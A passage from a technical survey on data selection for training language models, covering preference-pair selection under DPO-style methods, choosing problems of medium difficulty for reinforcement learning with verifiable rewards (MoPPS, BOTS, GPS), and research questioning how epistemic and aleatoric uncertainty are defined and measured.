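DRTS had the best or joint-best score under IPO and SimPO, but random selection came much closer to it than under DPO. Under SimPO, random selection trailed DRTS by 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between training runs with different seeds. DeltaQwen fell from first place to seventh under IPO and sixth under SimPO. InfoMax again scored poorly under both, and under IPO the model trained on its chosen pairs lost almost all its ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems.

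The quality gap doesn't fully explain the results for double Thompson sampling. Its pairs had a gap of only 0.27, yet under IPO they worked as well as DeltaUCB's, which had a gap of 2.59. The need for a large gap may therefore come partly from DPO.

### Why uncertainty worked in online training

In the DeepMind experiment, Asghari and colleagues also selected the pair with the most uncertain choice, and it gave the best results of the four methods they compared. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

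| | ActiveUltraFeedback | Online algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | 30 other models | The language model itself, as it learns |
| Pairs that train the language model | Only those sent to the judge | Those sent for a choice, plus the highest- and lowest-scoring answers |
| Training signal | The judge's label | The reward model's predicted probability |
| Uncertainty about a pair | Separate ranges for the two scores | Variance of the predicted choice across the ensemble |
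| Measure of success | Benchmarks | Win rate according to the simulator that supplied the choices |

Neither team varied any of these while keeping an uncertainty-seeking rule, so all of them remain untested as explanations. The most important difference seems to be which pairs train the language model. In the online algorithm, uncertain pairs improve the reward model, which is then used to select pairs with a large gap for training the language model. InfoMax's pairs have to serve both purposes. A direct test would use InfoMax to train the ensemble, then build the DPO dataset from the answers that the ensemble scores highest and lowest.

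The source of the answers may matter because one model's answers probably vary less in quality than those of 30 models, so an uncertain pair from one model is less likely to be two bad answers.

The two measures of uncertainty can also differ. Disagreement about the scores that leaves the predicted choice unchanged affects InfoMax but not the online rule. In the earlier example, where one head gives scores of 5 and 4 and another gives 1 and 0, InfoMax with $\beta = 1$ would put the first answer's probability of winning anywhere from 5% to 99%. Melikidze and colleagues limit shifts that move both scores together by penalising scores far from zero during training, but they did not try the online measure.

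A high win rate could hide a drop in benchmark accuracy caused by the online method. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with a weak judge could win over 90% of that judge's comparisons while its benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. DeepMind's simulator was a much stronger judge, but Asghari and colleagues reported no such benchmark scores.

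Active selection may not help even when training is online. Oh and colleagues compared it with random pairs in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent gain, and each round took about 20 times as long. Their rule selected the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's own implied scores. It did not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the result is only indirect evidence about InfoMax.

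Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, do estimate it, for the scores implied by the language model in training. They represent each pair by $g$, the difference between the gradients of the two scores with respect to the model's parameters, and select the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ sums $g g^{\top}$ over the pairs selected so far. A pair scores highly if learning from it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. Lin and colleagues argue that data chosen to improve a separate reward model may not improve the final language model, and they report better results than existing selection methods. Their model also writes new answers in every round, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of targeting its own uncertainty from that of using its current answers.

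## Choosing problems for training reasoning models

A program can check the answers to some problems, so people don't have to compare them. A mathematics problem has a known solution, and computer code either passes its tests or fails. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use such problems to train language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the correct attempts more probable.

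Checking the attempts takes almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into writing them, since each can run to thousands of words, and into training on them. A learner can therefore save a lot of computation by predicting which problems are worth attempting.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the attempts at one problem with one another. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has average reward $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}(r)$, the training signal for that attempt is its advantage:

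$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

The usual argument for problems of medium difficulty starts from the variance of the reward, which is $p(1-p)$ for success rate $p$ and is largest at $p = 1/2$. The table also gives the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure, which is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

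| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.010 | 8% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.210 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 99% |

One remedy, Dynamic Sampling, has the model attempt more problems than it needs and discards those whose attempts all receive the same reward. This makes every batch useful, but wastes the compute used to generate the discarded attempts.

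### A Beta distribution for each problem

MoPPS, a method introduced by Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, avoids this waste by predicting success rates from past attempts. It keeps a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, over each problem's success rate. The distribution's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, act as counts of successes and failures. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it narrows as the counts grow. Every problem starts at $\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$, which makes all success rates equally plausible.

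After $k$ attempts with $s$ successes, MoPPS updates the counts:

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + k - s.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is Bayes' rule for a fixed success rate. But the success rate changes as the model learns, so a smaller $\lambda$ shrinks the old counts towards their starting values.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the model solves a new problem in two of eight attempts. The success and failure counts become 3 and 7, with a mean of 0.3. The next time MoPPS selects the problem, the model succeeds in five of eight attempts. The new counts are $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 + 5 = 7$ successes and $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 + 3 = 7$ failures, so the mean is 0.5. Without discounting, the mean would be 0.44.

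MoPPS builds a batch using Thompson sampling. It draws one success rate from each candidate's distribution and selects the problems whose draws are closest to 0.5.

| History of the problem | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that a draw falls between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 10% |
| 0 of 8 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
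| 2 of 8 | Beta(3, 7) | 0.3 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 2 of 8, then 5 of 8 | Beta(7, 7) | 0.5 | 0.13 | 29% |

MoPPS updates its distribution over a problem's success rate only when the model attempts that problem. If the model fails a problem eight times early in training, the distribution stays at Beta(1, 9) until MoPPS selects that problem again, even if the model has since learned to solve it.

Qu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the estimated success rate, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound settles above 0.5, so it guarantees nothing better than always guessing one half. The experiments are more persuasive, because the rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose above 0.5 on all three kinds of task.

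The tasks were competition mathematics, a number puzzle called Countdown, and geometry problems with diagrams. The mathematics models were versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the models for the other two tasks were Qwen2.5 models. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks for mathematics, and accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind for the other tasks.

| Task and model size | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: Dynamic Sampling | Accuracy: MoPPS | Attempts: random or MoPPS | Attempts: Dynamic Sampling |
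|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 48.6% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 737,000 | 2,933,000 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 287,000 | 1,147,000 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 69.9% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 246,000 | 1,141,000 |
| Countdown, 7 billion | 77.8% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 246,000 | 1,006,000 |
| Geometry, 3 billion | 40.7% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 492,000 | 1,262,000 |
| Geometry, 7 billion | 46.2% | 48.1% | 48.2% | 328,000 | 782,000 |

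MoPPS roughly matched Dynamic Sampling with 58% to 78% fewer attempts. It scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than random selection with the same number of attempts. On mathematics, part of that gain arose because training on random problems became unstable and performance collapsed.

On Countdown, accuracy dropped when MoPPS did not discount older attempts, and also when it used only the latest ones. Qu and colleagues turned discounting off for mathematics because the success rates changed more slowly.

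### Problems the model has not attempted

MoPPS updates its distribution for a problem only when the model attempts that problem. Its own tests used small pools of 2,000 to 7,500 problems, and MoPPS selected each problem about 5 to 29 times on average, with eight attempts each time. With a larger pool, most of the distributions would still be at their starting values when training ended.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, add evidence from other models. Their mathematics pool has 54,400 problems, and a run of 100 steps with 256 problems each cannot reach even half of them. For every problem, BOTS needs the success rates of a weak and a strong reference model, which the dataset already supplies. It estimates the current model's position between the two from the latest batch. For an unattempted problem that the weak model solves with probability $p_w$ and the strong one with probability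 $p_s$, the prediction is

$$\tilde{p} = \mu\,p_s + (1-\mu)\,p_w.$$

Suppose the weak model averages 30% on the latest batch, the strong one 70% and the current model 40%. Then $\mu$ is 0.25, and a problem with $p_w = 0.2$ and $p_s = 0.8$ has a predicted success rate of 0.35. BOTS makes 16 attempts at each selected problem and gives predictions a tenth of the weight of real attempts. It therefore adds 1.6 imaginary attempts to the problem's counts, of which 0.56 are successes. It also discounts every problem's old counts at each step, so an early run of failures no longer rules a problem out indefinitely.

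The table shows how many steps each method took to match random selection's best score, as a percentage of the steps random selection needed. "Past attempts only" imitates MoPPS without discounting.

| Model and subject | Fixed order, easy to hard | Past attempts only | Predictions only | BOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 85% | 89% | 73% | 72% |
| 1.5 billion, code | never | 109% | 79% | 77% |
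| 1.5 billion, logic | never | never | never | 105% |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 76% | 70% | 61% | 63% |
| 7 billion, code | never | 84% | 76% | 106% |
| 7 billion, logic | 95% | 69% | 91% | 50% |

Predictions helped most at the start, when selection based on past attempts was almost random. Later, relying on predictions alone meant selecting too many problems that the model already solved every time. Combining predictions with past attempts worked best for the smaller model, but for the larger one it had a clear lead only on logic. BOTS mainly saved time, since its best scores after the full run were only 0% to 5% higher (relative) than with random selection.

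### One small model for all problems

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate distributions with a network of 20 million parameters. The method, called GPS, turns the text of each problem into a list of numbers. The network combines this list with a random vector $z$, whose distribution depends on the results of the latest batch and so tracks the current model's ability. The network then predicts the model's success rate on every problem in the pool, including those the model has never attempted.

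GPS averages the predicted success rate over several draws of $z$ and favours problems whose average is near 0.5. It also favours problems that differ from one another and from the previous batch. Exploration comes from this preference for variety, because uncertainty about a problem's success rate does not make GPS more likely to select that problem.

The mathematics pool had 40,315 problems and the Countdown pool had 20,000, and each run lasted about one pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks or two Countdown tests, with training hours in brackets.

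| Task and model size | Random | MoPPS | Dynamic Sampling | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 54.9% (16) | 55.4% (17) | 56.5% (30) | 56.5% (16) |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 65.5% (40) | 65.9% (42) | 67.0% (77) | 67.4% (49) |
| Countdown, 4 billion | 62.5% (2.9) | 63.4% (2.8) | 66.2% (4.9) | 66.6% (3.4) |
| Countdown, 8 billion | 62.9% (4.3) | 65.7% (4.3) | 68.5% (6.9) | 68.6% (5.0) |

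GPS matched Dynamic Sampling with about a third of the attempts. MoPPS gained only about half a point over random selection on mathematics, compared with about three points on its own smaller pool, as expected when problems rarely repeat. Removing the preference for variety from GPS substantially lowered its accuracy, so its lead over MoPPS does not come from better predictions alone.

### Looking for random outcomes

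When a learner chooses images to label, BALD ignores noise and looks for disagreement between models. Problem-selection methods do nearly the opposite. They favor problems that the language model solves about half the time, because it learns from the contrast between its own successes and failures. If the learner is already sure of that success rate, BALD would skip the problem, since another attempt would reveal almost nothing new about the rate.

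The law of total variance shows the difference. If the Beta distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the variance of the next outcome splits into

$$m(1-m) = \underbrace{m(1-m) - v}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{v}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

A new problem, with Beta(1, 1), and a problem with Beta(7, 7) both have a total uncertainty of 0.25. This splits into 0.167 aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic for the new problem, and 0.233 aleatoric and 0.017 epistemic for the familiar one. A learner that wanted to know the success rates would attempt the new problem, but the familiar one is the better choice for the next training step.

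Epistemic uncertainty about the success rate is therefore useful only for finding good problems. Attempting a problem whose success rate is uncertain can reveal that the rate is near one half, which helps if the learner can return to that problem or use the result to predict the success rates of other problems.

Shen and colleagues tested how much this exploration contributes by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using BOTS with and without posterior sampling. Without sampling, BOTS selected the problems whose mean success rates were closest to 0.5. It found more useful problems early on, but their share fluctuated more later. It reached random selection's best score in 81% of the steps random selection took, compared with 64% with sampling, but its own best score was 7% above random selection's, compared with 5% with sampling. Shen and colleagues judged the two versions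 very similar in performance and recommended sampling mainly for stability. The difference may be small partly because BOTS updates its predictions for unattempted problems anyway, so it can discover good ones without exploring.

*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a problem a lower score when its success rate is more uncertain. The score is the probability that a group of attempts will include both successes and failures, averaged over the problem's Beta distribution. With eight attempts, the score is 97% for Beta(7, 7) and 78% for Beta(1, 1), although a rule based only on the means would rank the two equally. MaPP beat the strongest competing method by up to 2.45 percentage points, but it also changes how GRPO calculates advantages, so the gain can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

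### Whether one half is the right target

Under GRPO, the variance $p(1-p)$ overstates the advantage of problems with a success rate of one half. A problem with a success rate of 0.1 has 36% of the maximum variance but still gives a mixed group of eight attempts 57% of the time, or 81% with the 16 attempts that BOTS uses. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same sum of squared advantages, whether one attempt succeeded or half of them did. By this measure, difficulty affects how often a group provides a signal but not the size of that signal. A success rate of one half is still best, but anything between 0.3 and 0.7 is almost as good.

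A target success rate of 0.5 is also the safest choice when the estimates are poor. Qu and colleagues tried targets of 0.3 and 0.7 on Countdown, and both gave lower accuracy than 0.5. The lower target put more problems that the model always failed into the batches, and the higher one put in more that it always solved. Selecting problems near 0.5 also helped with a different training algorithm, PPO, which was run with only one attempt per problem and so had no groups of attempts to compare. It raised accuracy on Countdown from 62.3% with random problems to 69.1%.

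Other experiments give stronger support for avoiding extremes of difficulty than for any exact target. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), three models trained on problems of medium difficulty scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than the same models trained on the full data. Training only on hard problems lowered the scores by 1.1 to 11.2 points.

*Beyond Variance* (2026) presents a counterexample with two training problems. One was easy and the other hard, so rare failures on the first and rare successes on the second gave strong signals. Training on this pair with a modified version of GRPO consistently worked better than using ordinary GRPO on two problems chosen for the high variance of their past accuracy. Training on the easy and hard pair with ordinary GRPO gave worse results, so the best difficulty depends partly on the training algorithm.

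Difficulty is also hard to measure at the extremes. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and a learner could easily mistake the problem for one the model cannot solve. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how reliable such difficulty labels are.

A more basic limitation is that the success rate does not measure what the model would learn. A model that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time, so the question looks ideal, but rewarding lucky guesses may teach the answer without the reasoning. Two problems with the same success rate can also differ in how much they help the model with other problems. EPIG addresses a similar problem in labelling by measuring how much information one label gives about the predictions that matter. MoPPS, BOTS and GPS have no such measure, though GPS's preference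 for variety discourages repeated training on similar problems.

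## Tests of whether uncertainty estimates measure what the choice needs

When a learner needs fewer labels than a baseline, the reason may be a good uncertainty estimate, but it may also be a better network, more varied batches or a weak baseline. Researchers have therefore tested the estimates separately, on problems where they can calculate the right answer or on images that many people have labelled. Two papers from mid-2026 found that the usual estimates often don't measure what a learner needs to know to choose data.

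### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young describes a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At input 0, every label is a fair coin flip, independent of $J$. At input 1, the label equals $J$. All the training data come from input 0, but the learner has to predict the label at input 1.

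The learner can only forecast 50%, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty about the label, so the aleatoric part is zero. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and $J$, is therefore the full 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit even after a million labels at input 0, because those labels give no information about $J$. A single label at input 1 reduces it to zero.

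This conflicts with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. By that definition the uncertainty at input 1 is not epistemic, so it would have to be aleatoric, yet the aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the standard measure and the standard definition, and proposes a division into three parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain if the learner knew $J$.
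- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

The conclusion still holds when labels are noisy. If labels at input 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty there is 0.531 bits, the same as in the earlier example, where the two models predicted 0.9 and 0.1. On average, one label at input 1 lowers this to 0.211 bits, and a second lowers it to 0.120. Any number of labels at input 0 would leave the uncertainty at input 1 at 0.531 bits.

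A little overlap between the sources reduces epistemic uncertainty only slowly. If one training label in a thousand comes from input 1, the uncertainty eventually falls to zero, but Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of it remains after 780 labels.

### What "reducible" means for a learner with a pool

One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise notes that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

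Young answers that anyone who makes this reply concedes the main point, because reducibility then depends on the available data as well as on the uncertainty. Young also argues that researchers still follow the narrower definition in practice. They validate estimators by showing that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has that decline built into its formula.

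The difference matters when a learner's pool contains only input 0. Under the narrow definition, the learner would treat its uncertainty at input 1 as noise and stop gathering labels, although one label from outside the pool would resolve it. Under the broad definition, it would treat the uncertainty as epistemic and might use its whole labeling budget on the pool without learning anything about input 1. A prediction-oriented score such as EPIG avoids both mistakes, provided the model correctly describes how the labels are related. It gives every input in this pool a score of zero for the target, so the user can see that another source of data is needed.

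If the pool contains both inputs, even BALD makes the right choice, because it gives input 0 a score of 0 bits and input 1 a score of 1 bit. So the construction is mainly a warning about inputs the learner cannot query, such as atomic structures that a FLARE simulation never reaches.

### The value of one observation

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation $Z$ reduces the epistemic uncertainty about a target label $Y_*$. Averaged over the possible data, the reduction is

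$$I(J; Y_* \mid D) - I(J; Y_* \mid D, Z) = I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y_*, D).$$

We can derive it by writing the information that $Y_*$ and $Z$ together give about $J$ in two ways, with $Y_*$ before $Z$ and with $Z$ before $Y_*$, and rearranging the terms. The first term on the right is all the information $Z$ gives about $J$, which is all that BALD counts. The second is the information $Z$ would still give about $J$ once the target label is known. Subtracting it removes information about $J$ that does not help with the target.

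The reduction in epistemic uncertainty from an observation can be negative. Suppose $J$ and $Y_*$ are independent fair bits, and $Z$ indicates only whether they match. Before the learner sees $Z$, knowing $J$ would not help it predict $Y_*$, so the whole bit of uncertainty about $Y_*$ counts as aleatoric. After it sees $Z$, knowing $J$ would reveal $Y_*$, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. The learner's forecast for $Y_*$ is 50% both times, so the observation has changed only how the uncertainty about $Y_*$ is classified.

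The value cannot be negative if $J$ includes everything that connects the labels. $Z$ and $Y_*$ are then independent given $J$, and the formula reduces to the mutual information between the two labels, which EPIG averages over its targets.

Young's main example of a negative value uses a Gaussian process whose training inputs lie between −3 and 3. $J$ determines only how strongly the function varies outside that range, so uncertainty about the function itself counts as aleatoric, even though data from the range reduce it. At input 4, the epistemic term rose at every step, from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. Young concludes that data from the training range have zero or negative value. But more data cannot raise the total uncertainty about the target label on average, so the increase does not mean that the forecasts get worse.

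The same property can be used to test whether the training data can reveal $J$. If they cannot, the epistemic term never falls as data accumulate, so a clear fall proves that they can. Young ran the test ten times on a problem where the data could not reveal $J$ and ten times on one where they could, and it gave the right result every time. If the term stays flat, that doesn't prove the data cannot reveal $J$, because the term may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also requires the exact epistemic term, which a user can calculate only when the prior is known, as it is when the training data are simulated.

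### Two ways that ensemble disagreement can mislead

Young proves two results about ensembles. The first applies to networks trained on many simulated tasks, as tabular foundation models are. Suppose each task is a copy of the noisy two-input problem with its own hidden bit. The network receives only labels from input 0, so the forecast for input 1 with the lowest average log loss is 50%. As training continues, every member of the ensemble learns this forecast, and their disagreement vanishes even though the epistemic uncertainty remains 0.531 bits. Samples from the true posterior would instead predict 90% half the time and 10% the other half.

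The proof assumes that the network can represent the best forecast, that no other forecast is equally good, and that training gets arbitrarily close to it from any random start. It also assumes that the measure of disagreement is bounded, continuous, and zero when all ensemble members agree. In ten repetitions with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000.

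Frey's method for choosing rows to label also uses a tabular foundation model, but it avoids this problem because it needs no ensemble.

The second result covers a linear model with more weights than training examples, noise-free labels and many settings that fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent adjusts only the combinations of weights that the data constrain and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at input $x$ is

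$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $x$ that lies in directions the training inputs do not cover. A Bayesian learner whose prior on the weights has standard deviation $\tau$ would have a variance of $\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$. Starting weights with twice the prior's spread therefore make the ensemble's variance four times too large. In Young's experiment, with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 models, the median difference from this formula was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian one only when $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$.

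In this second case, the variance is wrong by the same factor at every input, so a learner that ranks a pool by variance would make the same choice as the Bayesian one. A learner that compares the variance with a fixed threshold, or adds it to a reward, would query or explore too much or too little. Adding fixed random networks to the ensemble members, as in the DeepMind reward model, gives the designer more control over the scale of the variance, but the designer still has to choose that scale well.

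Practical ensembles lie between Young's two cases. Calibration tests may miss the problem. For example, a 50% forecast at input 1 is perfectly calibrated over many tasks, because the label is 1 in half of them. A better check would compare each forecast with the true probabilities for that input.

### Regret and repeated human labels

Paplhám and colleagues make this comparison using images that several people have labelled. They treat the distribution of people's labels for each image as the true probabilities. A model's regret on an image is how much its expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, which uses those true probabilities. Mutual information estimates this regret under log loss, so regret is a natural test of epistemic uncertainty.

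Regret depends on the loss. If 90% of people call an image a cat and a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 55%, the regret under log loss is 0.42 bits. If the only penalty is for naming the wrong class, the regret is zero, because the model still names the most likely one.

Without repeated labels, researchers usually judge epistemic uncertainty by other tasks. One is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Another is active learning. Paplhám and colleagues show that each task has a different ideal score:

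| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more common the input is in the other source than in the training source |
| Active learning, one label | The expected fall in error across all inputs after labelling this one and retraining |
| Finding regret | The current model's excess error on this input |

The first score ignores labels, so it can flag an unfamiliar image that the model classifies correctly. The third can be high for a rare image whose label would teach the model little about other images. Paplhám and colleagues had each score select a fifth of the input range in a one-dimensional example where they could compute every score exactly. For any two of these three tasks, at most 35% of the inputs that either score selected were selected by both.

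### Fourteen methods in different orders

The benchmark covers fourteen methods. Three use Monte Carlo dropout or a variant that drops individual connections, and three are ensembles or versions of them that need less compute. Three approximate a posterior over the weights, one of them over only the last layer's weights. Two use a single network and measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. The last three have the network output a distribution over class probabilities.

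The images come from three sources. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The DCIC collection provides eight datasets, on subjects including plankton and trees, with several labels per image. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces with people's guesses at each person's age.

Paplhám and colleagues scored each method on regret by removing the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first and tracking the average regret on the rest. They scaled the result so that it measures how well the method orders the images rather than the overall quality of the predictions. The table shows how six of the fourteen methods ranked on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is the best.

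| Method | Out-of-distribution detection, similar images | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, squared error in the probabilities | Regret, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| DDU, density of internal features | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Evidential network, outputs a distribution | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| SWAG, posterior from late training steps | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
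| Variational network | 9 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| SNGP, distance between internal features | 12 | 10 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

The evidential network was best at ordering its predictions by their regret under log loss, but it also had the most of this regret left before scaling, and it ranked only twelfth in accuracy. A method's uncertainty estimates can therefore show which of its predictions are worse even when it predicts poorly overall.

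Random variation explains little of the disagreement between tasks. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Regret's correlation with active learning was only 0.18, and its correlation with out-of-distribution detection was 0.18 for similar images and 0.04 for very different ones. On DCIC, regret's median correlation was 0.21 with out-of-distribution detection and −0.06 with active learning. Age estimation was a partial exception, with moderate correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 between regret and out-of-distribution detection.

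Each method retrained its own network, so the active-learning ranks also reflect the quality of those networks. Across 31 selection rules that all retrained the same kind of network, rules that led to higher accuracy also tended to leave less average regret (correlation 0.76 under log loss). The correlation between accuracy and how well the model's uncertainty ordered its regret was only 0.17.

### Selecting labels by the true regret

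Because the pools in DCIC and APPA-REAL have repeated labels, Paplhám and colleagues could also give the learner a perfect estimate of its current regret and let it select the images with the highest regret. On most of the DCIC datasets, each learner started with 500 labels and added 500 in each of eight rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent for four datasets where the learner saw only each image's most common label.

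| Dataset | Random, average of rounds | True regret, average | Best standard score, average | Random, last round | True regret, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Pig | 51.0 | 47.7 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Plankton | 87.2 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| Turkey | 81.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 85.5 |

On each of the seven DCIC datasets in this test, all nine standard scores, including total entropy and margin sampling, had a higher average than the true regret. Averaged over the rounds, the true regret did worse than random selection on six of the seven datasets, but by the last round it did better than random on five. Its weakness was therefore mostly in the early rounds, when a model with few labels has large errors on many kinds of image and may gain little from the most unusual ones. Selecting 500 images at once without checking for near-copies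 may also have hurt its results, but the standard scores were used in the same way.

When the learner saw the full distribution of people's answers instead of one label, selecting by true regret performed within 3% of random selection on all seven datasets. In age estimation with full distributions, selecting by true regret beat random selection for all fourteen methods. The ensemble's average error was 6.32 years with random selection, 6.12 with true regret and 6.09 with its own epistemic estimate. So even a perfect measure of current regret does not reliably show what to label next.

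In the benchmark, separating epistemic uncertainty from noise also showed little sign of improving selection. On CIFAR-10, 13 methods chose images to label using their epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty estimates in turn. Under log loss, the aleatoric estimate gave the highest accuracy for seven methods, the epistemic for three and the total for three, though many of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. For seven of the benchmark's 14 methods, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked the test images very similarly, with correlations above 0.9.

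Earlier researchers had taken correlations between a method's estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the method fails to separate them. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true values can be correlated too, because models often make their largest errors on images that people also find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true values was 0.87. Most current datasets therefore can't be used to test whether a method separates the two well. On two DCIC datasets where total error and regret differed more, combining a method's two estimates usually improved little on using the better one alone.

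### Uncertainty defined by the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that these mismatches arise because people use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They would define uncertainty by the user's decision and its loss, as Huang and colleagues do in their loss-driven scores.

How much of that uncertainty can be reduced depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy that gathers the data. Young also holds that it depends on where the data comes from. Bickford Smith and colleagues add the learner, because a network that updates badly may stay uncertain even with the right labels. Since nobody has infinite data, they recommend estimating how much the next few labels would help instead of trying to identify the uncertainty that could never be removed.

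They also explain why the usual epistemic term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data will eventually remove. Suppose a learner considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Its forecast for the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average entropy over the possible biases is 0.72 bits, so the epistemic term is the difference, 0.28 bits. More tosses will eventually remove none of the 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads. The estimate of 0.28 bits is correct only as an average over the coins the learner thinks possible.

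BALD can still be useful, because choosing the next query requires only a short-term estimate. In two simple simulations with exact posteriors, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD was closer to the information one more observation would actually give about the parameters than to the eventual fall in predictive entropy. In separate active-learning experiments, BALD selected better labels than total entropy did, even though total entropy tended to estimate that eventual fall better.

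*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) also questions the two-way division, reporting that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty directly contradict each other. By contrast, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the need for the distinction to practical applications with safety requirements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also co-authored the regret benchmark, so one can support the distinction and still want a separate test for each task.

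In a more recent defence, Sale and colleagues say that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" (quoted in Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*). Young's two-input problem partly supports them, because the mutual information there correctly attributes the uncertainty to missing knowledge. The mistake is to assume that more of the same data would supply that knowledge. The results on ensembles likewise concern a way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, not the concept itself. But the defence does not resolve the practical objection that a single number for epistemic uncertainty is not enough to determine which data a learner should gather.

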